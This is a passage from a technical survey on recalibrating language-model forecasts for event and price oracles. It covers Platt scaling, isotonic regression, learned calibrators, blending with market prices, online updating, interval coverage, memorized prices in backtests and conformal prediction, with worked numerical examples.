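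Temperature probably caused most of the loss, since nine of the eleven mismatched settings had a different temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that quantization can also cause failures on its own, but their averages don't establish this. Even the averages for models run at a single temperature include thresholds fitted at other temperatures.

Using the largest of the twelve thresholds restored the intended coverage in nearly every case, though it can make the lists longer than necessary. A more elaborate method estimated the current settings from the model's probabilities. For one model on CommonsenseQA, its lists averaged 4.96 of the five possible answers, so they almost always contained the right answer but were useless for making a decision. The average was 1.49 when the settings matched.

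This experiment used questions with settled answers, not forecasts, and its models were much smaller than those most oracles would use, so the losses may differ in size for a forecasting oracle. The cause of the losses still applies, because any threshold or recalibration map fitted to a model's probabilities depends on the settings that produced them. The exact temperature formula applies only to an oracle that reads token probabilities. If a model instead writes "80%" in its answer, changing the temperature changes how much that number varies between runs, and the effect on calibration has to be tested separately.

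A new model version has different weights, so its forecasts can change in less predictable ways. Even when the average Brier score barely changes, as it did between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, the old recalibration map may no longer fit.

An operator can detect a change in the model before any contract resolves, unlike a change in how evidence relates to outcomes. The operator can save a set of prompts, including the news and prices, and run them again after an update. If the new forecasts differ from the old ones by more than repeated runs of the old version differ from each other, the old calibration map is no longer safe to use. The operator still needs resolved questions to tell whether the new forecasts are better calibrated.

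## Experiments in recalibrating event forecasts

An operator can often correct a miscalibrated oracle without changing the model, by fitting a recalibration map to resolved questions and applying it to later forecasts. This takes little computation and usually works on questions like those used for the fitting. Experiments have given conflicting results on how well it works on other questions, and even on whether to move language models' forecasts away from 50% or towards it.

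### Three recalibration maps

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every forecast by one number, T, using the same formula as a model's temperature setting. The operator applies it after the forecast, so it also works on probabilities the model writes as text. To fit T, the operator tries different values on the resolved questions and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss, where each forecast's log loss is −ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

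Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b:

log-odds(p′) = a × log-odds(p) + b

Suppose an oracle has made 100 forecasts of 80%, of which 60 came true, and 100 forecasts of 20%, of which 5 came true. Platt scaling with a slope of 1.21 and an intercept of −1.27 turns 80% into 60% and 20% into 5%, which matches the observed rates. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it always moves 80% and 20% by equal amounts in opposite directions. Its best fit is 77.5% and 22.5%, both 17.5 points too high. The oracle overestimates the chance of yes in both groups, so its forecasts need to be lowered together, which requires an intercept.

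Isotonic regression requires only that a higher forecast never get a lower corrected value. The operator sorts the forecasts, calculates how often the outcome was yes at each stated probability, and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecast has the lower frequency of yes.

| Stated probability | Questions | Yes outcomes | Frequency | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
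| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |

Here the events forecast at 80% happened less often than those forecast at 70%, so the two groups merge into one with 20 yes outcomes in 30 questions. The resulting step function can fit any rising pattern, but it can also fit random variation. If all ten events in the last group had happened, the map would turn 90% into 100%, and a trader who believed it would buy at any price below a dollar.

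Estimating even the two parameters of Platt scaling takes a fair amount of data. If a calibrated oracle gives only forecasts of 80% or 20%, the slope can be estimated to within about ±0.35 from 100 resolved questions and ±0.7 from 25. An operator with 25 questions on a topic could therefore get a slope of 0.5 or 1.5 even though the oracle needs no correction.

### Hedging and overconfidence

A fixed slope avoids fitting to chance, provided the slope is well chosen. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater in which ten agents search for evidence separately and forecast each question. Its final step multiplies the log-odds of the combined forecast by √3, about 1.73, with no intercept. The value comes from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts.

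A forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.405. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 0.702, a probability of about 67%. The same multiplication raises the log-odds of a 90% forecast from 2.197 to 3.806, a probability of about 98%. Whether this improves the forecasts depends on how often such events happen. If they happen with frequency q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

| Forecast | Expected Brier score if 97% of such events occur | If 80% occur |
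|---|---|---|
| 90%, uncorrected | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 98%, corrected | 0.029 | 0.192 |

The correction gains 0.005 when the original forecast was too cautious and loses 0.022 when it was too confident. It has no net effect when the true frequency is halfway between the two forecasts, at about 94%.

On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, multiplying the log-odds of the average of ten forecasts by √3 clearly helped, lowering the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The Bridgewater researchers also fitted several recalibration maps, either on the same questions (leaving out the one to be corrected) or on an older benchmark with different questions.

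| Map | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on the older benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line (least squares) | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |
| *No correction* | *0.1140* | | |

The last column is a small test of distribution shift. When the fitting data came from the older benchmark, Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement. Isotonic regression, whose step function had adapted to the older questions, kept only about a seventh.

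The researchers conclude that language models hedge, probably because of training on human ratings, but the two reasoning traces they give as examples are weak evidence. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. It had found that such rises happen about 61% of the time, so 60% was a sensible forecast. In the other, it first put the chance that a swimming record would survive at 98%, then lowered it to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Both events happened, but a single outcome for each forecast can't show that its probability was too low.

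Averaging may explain more of the caution. Suppose two agents start from even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the odds to 4 to 1. Each agent says 80%, so the average is 80%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The same problem affects groups of people. Moving the superforecasters' combined forecasts away from 50% also improved them, and the best slope was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for Bridgewater's system.

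In Bridgewater's own later work, the same slope made forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied it to GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, and the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The model's prompt said that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and made it more useful to push forecasts away from 50%.

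One difference is that this experiment seems to have corrected single forecasts. One passage in the paper describes them as ensemble means, but the uncorrected score of 0.1517 is that of single runs, while the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417. A single run contains both information and random error, and multiplying its log-odds enlarges both. The gap of 0.010 between single runs and the mean of ten implies that GPT-5.1's forecasts typically varied by 10 or 11 percentage points between runs. The same calculation for the earlier system, whose single forecasts scored 0.1182, gives about 7 points.

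This explanation needs a direct test, since neither paper reports the effect of √3 on both single and averaged forecasts from the same model. The papers also used different models and question dates. Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether the worsening of 0.0025 was larger than chance would produce, and their score gave the 243 market questions the same total weight as the 1,344 dataset questions.

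Single forecasts made without search are often overconfident. Nel found this for most of the models tested on Kalshi questions, and *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) found the same on Metaculus and Polymarket. So there is no general answer to whether language models hedge too much. An operator fitting a correction has to keep the number of runs fixed, as well as the prompt and the evidence, because switching from one run to an average of ten could reverse the correction the oracle needs.

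### Corrections for each source

Even when the method of forecasting stays the same, different kinds of question may need different corrections. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, studied this with an agent that searches the web step by step and updates a written summary of its evidence. (This is the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, not the meteorologist who decomposed the Brier score.) His test used 400 ForecastBench questions from nine sources, and his version of Platt scaling adds an offset δₛ for each source s:

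log-odds(p′) = a × log-odds(p) + b + δₛ

All sources share the slope and intercept. The fitting procedure minimises log loss plus the sum of the squared offsets, which keeps an offset close to zero unless there is good evidence for a larger one. A source with only a few resolved questions therefore gets almost the same correction as the others.

Murphy reports that forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on series from DBnomics, a collection of public statistics. For DBnomics, Murphy's system bypassed the language model, which had trouble with seasonal data, and used a statistical tool that looks for similar periods in the past. The difference therefore doesn't show that a language model's confidence varied between the two sources.

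An offset can't correct overconfidence on both sides of 50%. Suppose events forecast at 90% happen 80% of the time and those forecast at 10% happen 20% of the time. Both forecasts should move towards 50%, but an offset that lowers 90% to 80% also lowers 10% to about 5%. A separate slope for each source would solve this but would require fitting more numbers.

A larger problem with using a single correction for all sources is that whether it helps can depend on the mix of sources. If events forecast at 90% happen 97% of the time in one source and 80% of the time in another, changing 90% to 98% improves the overall score only when more than about 82% of these forecasts come from the first source. The correction could therefore improve an operator's score on a benchmark dominated by one database but worsen it on a prediction market.

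With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear overall benefit from either ordinary Platt scaling or the version with offsets. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, both methods produced small gains on the Brier Index, defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier). (An increase from 70 to 71 means the Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.084.) When the model also saw the market price or a base rate, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points and the version with offsets added 0.98. Without a price or base rate, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80 points. Recalibration probably had less to correct when the prompt already included a reasonable price or base rate.

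Murphy's test may also overstate the maps' benefit. Some ForecastBench questions ask whether a value, such as a share price, will be higher after 7, 30 and 90 days, and Murphy treats each date as a separate record. To test the map on the 30-day record, he fits it on all the other records, including the 7-day and 90-day results for the same share. If the share jumped in the first week and stayed high, all three records have the same answer. This overlap is common, since the test set's 791 outcomes come from only 355 distinct questions, and Murphy acknowledges that the results may be optimistic.

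Leaving out all records of a question at once would remove this overlap, but it wouldn't show whether the correction lasts, because the fit could include events that happened after the forecast, which a live operator wouldn't know. A better test would fit the map on one period and apply it to a later one. Murphy's two sets of questions were only two weeks apart, so they provide little evidence about lasting changes.

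### Calibrators that read the question

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression adjust a forecast using only its stated probability. A calibrator that also reads the question can adjust an 80% forecast about an election differently from an 80% forecast about a product launch, without the operator having to define categories.

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator of Dai and colleagues is a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, that takes the text of a question and another model's forecast as input. It outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, built from five Beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1). The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

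The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the distribution should be. For example, Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) have standard deviations of 20 and 7 percentage points, but both have a mean of 60%, so they get the same log loss whether or not the event happens. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the calibrator to match human forecasts as well. They used the distribution of users' forecasts for Metaculus and the prices over a market's lifetime for Polymarket. Variation in prices is a rougher measure of disagreement, because a price can also move when everyone learns the same news.

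The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions resolved before April 2025, tuned on 1,917 from April to July, and tested on 1,614 resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and ECE from 0.104 to 0.027. Platt scaling achieved most of this improvement, with a Brier score of 0.129 and an ECE of 0.034. The learned calibrator also raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742, which Platt scaling can't do because it never changes the order of forecasts. Training on outcomes alone, without human forecasts, gave a Brier score of 0.128, so the human forecasts contributed only a little.

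Dai and colleagues also tested the same calibrators under a real shift, using 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform absent from the training data. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B.

| Method | Brier, original platforms | Brier, Kalshi | ECE, original platforms | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.158 | 0.238 | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.251 | 0.079 | 0.148 |
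| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.244 | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.228 | 0.046 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration on the original platforms but worsened it on Kalshi, while the learned calibrator improved it on both. Results for the smaller Qwen3-8B were similar. This is some of the clearest evidence that an ordinary recalibration map can worsen calibration when the platform changes.

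The comparison is somewhat unfair to Platt scaling. As written in the paper, the formula multiplies the probability itself, not its log-odds, before converting the result back to a probability. It therefore always changes some forecasts that are already calibrated. If it keeps forecasts near 50% unchanged, it turns 95% into 86%. The learned calibrator also had about four times as many questions to train on. But isotonic regression, which doesn't have the formula problem, also failed on Kalshi.

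A change in the base rate probably explains part of the failure. On the original platforms, the recalibrated forecasts of even weak models were right about 82% of the time, which suggests that about four fifths of the questions resolved no. On Kalshi they were right only about 60% of the time, and 40% of the questions in Nel's Kalshi sample resolved yes. A recalibration map fitted to questions that rarely resolved yes would make forecasts too low when yes became more common. The base-rate correction might have fixed much of this error, but Dai and colleagues didn't test it.

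The learned calibrator may also depend on base rates more than its results suggest. When it received only the question and no model's forecast, its Brier score on the original platforms was 0.140, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected 0.146. It is too small to contain much information about the events, so it has presumably learned how often different kinds of question resolve yes. Those rates could become outdated when a platform changes its questions. On Kalshi, the calibrator's Brier score was 0.228, only a little better than the 0.24 from always forecasting a base rate of 40%.

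Yuan and colleagues built a calibrator that corrects forecasts for related questions together. For each question, another model writes its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen (where possible), and a series of broader or narrower versions. GPT-5.1 forecasts all of these questions, and a fine-tuned Qwen model with 35 billion parameters uses the forecasts and the reasoning behind them to produce corrected forecasts. Its training rewards accuracy, logical consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

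Traders can exploit an oracle that quotes inconsistent prices. Suppose it gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. A trader can buy the first contract at 40 cents, sell the second at 50, and keep at least 10 cents whatever happens, because the first contract pays whenever the second does. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 can make such inconsistencies larger. If an oracle gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, the total rises from 120% to about 131%.

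Yuan and colleagues trained their calibrator on questions published up to February 2026 and tested it on the 1,587 later questions. It lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, and the calibrator reduced the squared error in that sum by 89%. Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the Brier score improved only to 0.1476. A version trained without any reward for consistency scored 0.1370, so consistency wasn't the main source of the gain in accuracy.

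Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts lowered the Brier score to 0.1417 without any training, and the difference from the calibrator's score could be due to chance. For accuracy alone, repeated forecasts may therefore be the simpler choice, since the calibrator also needs about seven forecasts per question to cover the related questions. The calibrator's test questions came from a later period than its training questions but from the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how it would perform on a new platform.

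### Combining a model with an outside forecast

A market price or a crowd's forecast can improve an oracle even if the oracle's model never sees it. The operator can combine the two numbers afterwards. If g is the outside forecast and f is the model's, a simple combination is

h = g + λ(f − g)

A model's forecast f can be combined with an outside forecast g, such as a market price, by giving f a weight of λ and g a weight of 1 − λ. With a λ of 0.2, a model forecast of 55% and a market price of 70% combine to 67%. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows that the best λ depends on whether the model tends to disagree with the outside forecast in the right direction. If d = f − g is the disagreement and e = g − o is the outside forecast's error, where o is the outcome, then the best λ is −E[de]/E[d²]. Using it lowers the expected Brier score by E[de]²/E[d²] compared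 with the outside forecast alone.

Let d be the model's forecast minus the market's, and e the market's forecast minus the outcome. Suppose the average of d² is 0.04, so the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, and the average of de is −0.008. The best blend then gives the model a weight λ of 0.2, and its Brier score is 0.0016 lower than the market's. The model can be much less accurate than the market and still improve the blend, as long as it tends to differ from the market in the direction of the outcome.

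Tiwari and colleagues turned this into a method that adapts to each source. Its inputs are an outside forecast and the forecasts of four open language models, which see the question but not the outside forecast or any news. It works as follows:

1. Take only questions whose outcomes were available before the current forecast. With fewer than 150, use the outside forecast unchanged.
2. Find the weights for the five forecasts that minimise squared error on these questions. The weights must add up to 1 but can be negative.
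3. Find a second set of weights using only questions from the current source.
4. Mix the two sets. With n resolved questions from the source, its own weights count for n/(n + 50) and the general weights for the rest.
5. Combine the forecasts and apply isotonic regression, fitted only on combinations the method had made earlier and whose outcomes it then knew.

A source's own weights count for 17% when it has 10 resolved questions and 80% when it has 200. An operator could use the same rule to move from a recalibration map fitted on a large old dataset to one fitted on a small number of questions from actual use, starting with the old slope and relying more on the new one as evidence accumulated. The choice of 50 is a matter of judgement, since a smaller number would adapt faster but react more to chance.

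The researchers replayed 4,974 questions in date order, drawn from nine sources that included markets, forecasting crowds and economic data. The outside forecast had a Brier score of 0.0757 after Platt scaling, and the combined forecast improved this by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%), to about 0.0732. The best language model on its own was about 25% worse than the outside forecast. Recalibrating the outside forecast with isotonic regression instead gave a score of 0.0756, so the choice of recalibration method explains little of the gain.

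The result is more convincing than Halldórsson's trading regression, which was fitted to 53 markets and lost most of its profit on new ones. The earlier Bridgewater report supports the same conclusion. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, its system had a worse Brier score than the market (0.126 versus 0.111), but combining the two did better than the market alone.

Language models changed the outside forecast more in thinly traded markets and small crowds. Showing the models the outside forecast first roughly halved the benefit of combining the two, from 0.0015 to 0.0007, presumably because the models' forecasts moved towards it and so added less new information. Operators who plan to combine the forecasts later therefore have a reason to keep the price out of the prompt.

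The replay included whatever changes happened over the period, but it didn't isolate the effect of a sudden shift or a new source. The researchers made the language models' forecasts after the events, so they can't completely rule out leaked knowledge, although they used models with earlier training cutoffs. More complicated ways of combining the forecasts were about equally accurate. The improvement in the Brier score may reflect better discrimination as well as better calibration.

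### Updating the map as outcomes arrive

An operator who fits a recalibration map once has to decide when to refit it. Online methods avoid that decision by adjusting the correction after every outcome, much as some methods for price forecasts adjust their intervals.

In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023), Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas apply this idea to Platt scaling. A simple version compares the corrected forecast p′ with the outcome o and changes both numbers slightly:

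a ← a − η (p′ − o) × log-odds(p)

b ← b − η (p′ − o)

The step size η controls how quickly the map changes. Suppose η is 0.05, the map currently makes no correction, and an event with a forecast of 90% doesn't happen. The slope falls from 1 to 0.90 and the intercept from 0 to −0.045, so the next forecast of 90% becomes about 87%. If the event had happened, the next forecast of 90% would have risen only to 90.3%. Nine successes therefore roughly balance one failure, which is the ratio expected when 90% forecasts are well calibrated.

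The method in the paper uses a more efficient update and guarantees that its total log loss exceeds that of the best single slope and intercept, chosen with knowledge of all the outcomes, by at most an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. The extra loss per question therefore shrinks towards zero, even if the outcomes don't follow any stable pattern. But the best single slope and intercept may still fit poorly. If the first half of the questions needed a slope of 0.6 and the second half needed 1.6, no fixed slope would suit both.

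Calibeating, a method by Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart, groups an oracle's forecasts by stated probability and replaces each new forecast with the share of earlier events in the same group that happened. If 30 of the 50 events previously forecast at 80% happened, the next forecast of 80% becomes 60%. The method doesn't assume that the oracle's errors follow a particular curve. For any sequence of outcomes, it removes the calibration error in the Brier score and keeps the discrimination between groups, apart from an error from learning the frequencies that disappears over a long record.

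The corrected forecasts aren't guaranteed to be calibrated if an opponent chooses the outcomes. A version of calibeating that draws forecasts at random, like the forecaster in *Asymptotic Calibration*, can add that guarantee. Gupta and Ramdas apply calibeating to the output of online Platt scaling. The Platt map responds to general changes in confidence, and calibeating then removes errors that the map's curve can't fit.

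A running average reacts slowly to change. If 60% of the first 50 events forecast at 80% happen, and 90% of the next 50 do, the corrected forecast is still only 75% after all 100. Giving older outcomes less weight makes the average react faster, but it also adds random error because the average effectively relies on fewer outcomes. Using either method separately for each topic leaves even fewer outcomes for each correction.

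### When outcomes arrive late

All of these methods have to wait for contracts to resolve. If an oracle answers ten questions a day and each takes 90 days to resolve, it will make 900 forecasts after a relation shift before the first relevant outcome arrives. A better algorithm can't remove this delay, and neither can a refitting alarm that relies on the same outcomes.

Delayed outcomes also weaken the guarantees of online methods. Running 900 copies of the method in rotation can preserve them, because each copy then receives the outcome of its last forecast before it makes another. But each copy learns from only one question in 900, so it takes 900 times as many questions to guarantee the same limit on average loss. Methods that share outcomes between questions will usually learn faster.

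The outcomes that arrive first can also be misleading. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether different events will happen by the end of the year, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 15 questions have resolved, all yes. The other 85 are still open because a no becomes certain only at the deadline. A map fitted to the resolved questions would imply that these events always happen. The operator should wait until the deadline has passed for a whole group of questions, then fit the map to all of them.

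Short contracts resolve sooner, but a recalibration map fitted on them may not suit long ones. Another option is to compare forecasts on open contracts with later market prices. The Bridgewater researchers did this for 1,750 forecasts in August 2025, when only 64 of their markets had closed. Their system's mean squared difference from the market price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. On the closed markets, search also improved the Brier score from 0.361 to 0.100.

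Market prices can give an early warning of a fault in an oracle, such as a broken search tool. They are less suitable for fitting a recalibration map, because the map would pull the oracle's forecasts toward the market's even when the market is wrong.

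## Studies of price forecasts and their intervals

A recalibration map corrects the probability of a yes-or-no event, but a price can take thousands of values. A price forecaster therefore usually gives an interval, such as a 90% chance that a token will trade between $95 and $105 tomorrow. Most research on keeping such intervals calibrated uses statistical models. Fewer studies test language models, and only some of those involve prices.

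### Coverage, width and tails

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, so 90% intervals should contain the price about 90% of the time. Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster that says "between $0 and $1 million" on nine days out of ten, and "between $1 and $2" on the tenth, has 90% coverage and is useless. Analysts therefore also look at width, and often combine the two in the interval score:

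Score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the price falls outside the interval)

Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds, and α is the target miss rate. Lower scores are better. If the interval is $95 to $105 and the price ends at $92, the score is 10 for the width plus 20 × 3 for the $3 miss, or 70. An interval of $90 to $110 would have scored 20. If the price had ended at $101, the narrower interval would have scored 10 and the wider one 20.

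Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the bounds they believe. Lowering the bottom of a 90% interval by $1 adds $1 to the width but reduces the penalty by $20 if the price ends below the new bound. This improves the expected score only if the chance of such a fall is above 5%. The same reasoning applies to the upper bound, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side.

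Misses below and above the interval can matter differently to a user. If prices fall below a 90% interval on 9% of days and rise above it on 1%, coverage is still 90%, but a lender holding the token as collateral faces almost twice as many large falls as the 5% it planned for. A price $1 below the interval also lowers coverage as much as one $40 below it. A lender should therefore check the lower bound separately, along with the size of the misses.

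### Intervals stated by language models

GPT-4o did fairly well in an early test on stock returns. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) picked 100 months at random between 1926 and 2023, and 100 stocks in each. They gave the model up to ten years of each stock's monthly returns, without its name, and asked for an expected return and an 80% interval for the next month.

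GPT-4o's intervals contained the actual return 76.9% of the time. An earlier survey found only 36% coverage for company executives' 80% intervals, but the executives were forecasting the whole market, and GPT-4o had the past figures in its prompt. A fairer benchmark, which needs no language model, uses the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same past returns as the bounds. These intervals contained the actual return 79.0% of the time and were a little wider, averaging 25.5 percentage points compared with 23.4 for GPT-4o's.

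Returns fell below the model's lower bound 10.4% of the time, close to the intended 10%, so a lender using that bound would have estimated the risk almost correctly. Returns exceeded the upper bound 12.7% of the time, when that figure should also have been 10%. The model's average expected return was 2.2% a month, about twice the actual figure, so an investor using the central forecast would have been far too optimistic.

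In a separate task, GPT-4o ranked ten stocks by their likely return over the following week. It relied heavily on the previous week's returns, although stocks that had just risen tended to fall back. Its stated confidence averaged 73%. Chen and colleagues found no sign that using this confidence made the forecasts more accurate.

Newer models, tested on a wider range of quantities, gave intervals that contained the true value less often than claimed. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The models could search news from January to August 2025, and the questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%, which means it missed about twice as often as it should have. DeepSeek v3.2 had the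 worst, at 61.5%.

All the models gave wider intervals when their central estimates were less accurate, so the widths reflected some of the uncertainty. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. Asking for a percentage change instead of a price might therefore improve coverage, although questions with very large answers may also be harder for other reasons.

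Some of the questions may have been too easy. One of the three examples in the paper asks for a climate-finance pledge that governments had already agreed in November 2024. If the benchmark contains many such questions, the models' coverage on real forecasts is probably even lower.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased coverage from 65.4% to 72.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and by two or three percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Unlike KalshiBench, this test varied the effort within each model.

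Asking for a higher confidence level may not produce a wider interval. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave small language models estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers that were powers of ten rather than prices. On average, intervals with a stated confidence of 99% contained the answer only 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95%, and 64% at 99%.

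Their explanation is that on each attempt the model uses only part of the distribution of possible values, containing a share β of the total probability, as if it were the whole distribution. An interval with a target miss rate of α then covers β(1 − α) of the outcomes. If β is 0.65, coverage should be 59%, 62% and 64% at the three confidence levels, close to GPT-4o-mini's results.

If this theory is right, each attempt draws on a different slice of the possible values. An operator can correct for this by asking for a 90% interval many times, then using the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Averaging the bounds would not work, because it would leave out extreme values that appear in only some attempts.

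### When calibration removes the language model's signal

A correction can also achieve good calibration by discarding the language model's output. For example, Platt scaling with a slope of zero turns every forecast into the base rate. *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (Mohanty, 2026) describes a similar failure in forecasts of next-day market risk.

In that study, GPT-5.6 Luna read up to 25 headlines a day and scored their importance for American stocks from 0 to 100. A statistical model then combined the score with VIX or VXN, indices that measure the volatility implied by option prices. It made two forecasts for each of two funds, SPY and QQQ: the probability of an unusually large move and the squared return. The second forecast had the form

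variance = q × exp(c + d × z)

where q is the variance implied by options and z is (score − 50)/25. The model's c adjusts the general level and d controls the effect of the news score. The forecast of a large move added a similar term to its log-odds.

Mohanty fitted these numbers on 250 days in 2022 and required the news weights to be zero or positive, on the assumption that important news should not reduce risk. All four weights came out as zero, so the forecasts used information from the option market but none from the language model. With the same option prices, a score of 5 and a score of 97 gave the same forecast. The 856 later scores that Mohanty had already paid for could not affect the results.

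One reason may be that the headlines ran up to the close of trading, by which time option prices already reflected most of the news. The rank correlation between the news score and the size of SPY's next move was 0.14, but only 0.06 after controlling for VIX.

When the weights were allowed to be negative, all four became negative, but none of the forecasts improved on later data. The score barely affected the forecast for large moves in SPY. Its weight was only −0.005, so raising the score from 0 to 100 would lower a 10% forecast to 9.8%. A count of headlines improved one of the four forecasts but made two others worse.

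Mohanty recommends checking whether the score affects the forecast before paying for a full set of scores. The operator fits the correction on a small sample, then changes the score while keeping the other inputs fixed. If the forecast barely moves, more scores are not worth buying. Even if it does move, the forecast may be no better than before.

The zero weights come from a single turbulent year and might not appear in another. The later period was much calmer. A "large" move was one bigger than 90% of moves in the previous five years. About 10% of days would have qualified if conditions had stayed the same, but only 4.7% of SPY's days did. The model's input also included the date of each set of headlines, so its forecasts might reflect training data about what the market did next.

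### Memorized prices

A language model can do well in a backtest by recalling old prices, much as leaked answers improve scores on event benchmarks. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue that nobody can measure forecasting skill on dates covered by the training data, because skill and memory can produce the same answer. They found that models could recall exact economic and financial values from before their cutoff, even when the prompt told them to use only information available at an earlier date.

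According to the summary in *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o recalled closing levels of the S&P 500 share index with an error of less than 1% for dates in its training period, but made far larger errors for later dates. Such recall adds little to a next-day forecast if the model already has today's price, because the index usually moves less than 1% a day. It is a large advantage in a backtest of six-month forecasts.

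Memorized prices also distort coverage. Suppose a model has memorized the price on 40% of the dates in a backtest, and its 90% intervals contain the price on all of those dates and on 70% of the others. Coverage in the backtest is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%, but in live use it is 70%.

Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably stop a model from relying on memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that masking failed, and *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that the remaining details can identify the period. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a list of returns for an unnamed stock. Such a list is probably harder to recognise than a news story, but memory could still have affected some answers.

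A recall test can prove that a model has memorized a price but can't rule it out, since a different prompt might bring the price out. A drop in performance after the cutoff doesn't prove memorization by itself, because the market may also have changed. These limits make it hard to interpret the finding in *Look-Ahead-Bench* that most published trading agents stopped beating simple benchmarks after their cutoff.

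Live tests ensure that a model has not seen the outcomes in its training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scores forecasts made before the official release of economic indicators. Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen date, provided that the dates on the text are reliable.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to set the width of its intervals. It works with any forecaster, including a language model. In the basic version, split conformal prediction, the operator uses one set of data to build the forecaster and a separate set to measure its errors.

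Suppose the operator has 19 past errors, each measured as the distance between forecast and outcome. If the order of the data carries no information, the next forecast's error is equally likely to take any place when all 20 errors are ranked by size. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 18th smallest past error. If that past error is $4.20 and the new forecast is $100, an interval from $95.80 to $104.20 has at least a 90% chance of containing the price.

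With m past errors and a target miss rate of α, the operator uses the error whose rank is (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up. A 99% interval needs at least 99 past errors. With fewer, the rank is higher than m, and the only interval with the guarantee is infinitely wide.

The calculation is valid for good and bad forecasters alike, though a poor one gets wider intervals. It requires only that the new error be equally likely to take any rank, which follows if the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability.

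Market data aren't exchangeable, because volatile days tend to come in clusters. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, the 90% interval extends about 1.64% on each side of the central estimate. If the standard deviation rises to 2%, the same interval covers only 59% of outcomes, and at 3% it covers 42%. The central estimate may be as good as ever, but past errors no longer show how large new ones are likely to be.

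Conformal prediction can also correct intervals that a language model has stated. The operator measures how far each past outcome fell outside its interval, using a negative distance for outcomes inside, and finds the same ranked value as before. Moving both ends of the model's intervals outward by this value widens intervals that were too narrow, while a negative value moves the ends inward and narrows intervals that were too wide.

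Epstein and colleagues used this on their estimation puzzles and reached almost exactly the intended coverage. It lowered the average interval score by about 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals. They split one set of puzzles into 500 for measuring errors and 500 for testing, so the two halves were alike. An operator who measures errors this year and uses them next year can't be sure that the two years will be alike.

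### Adaptive conformal inference

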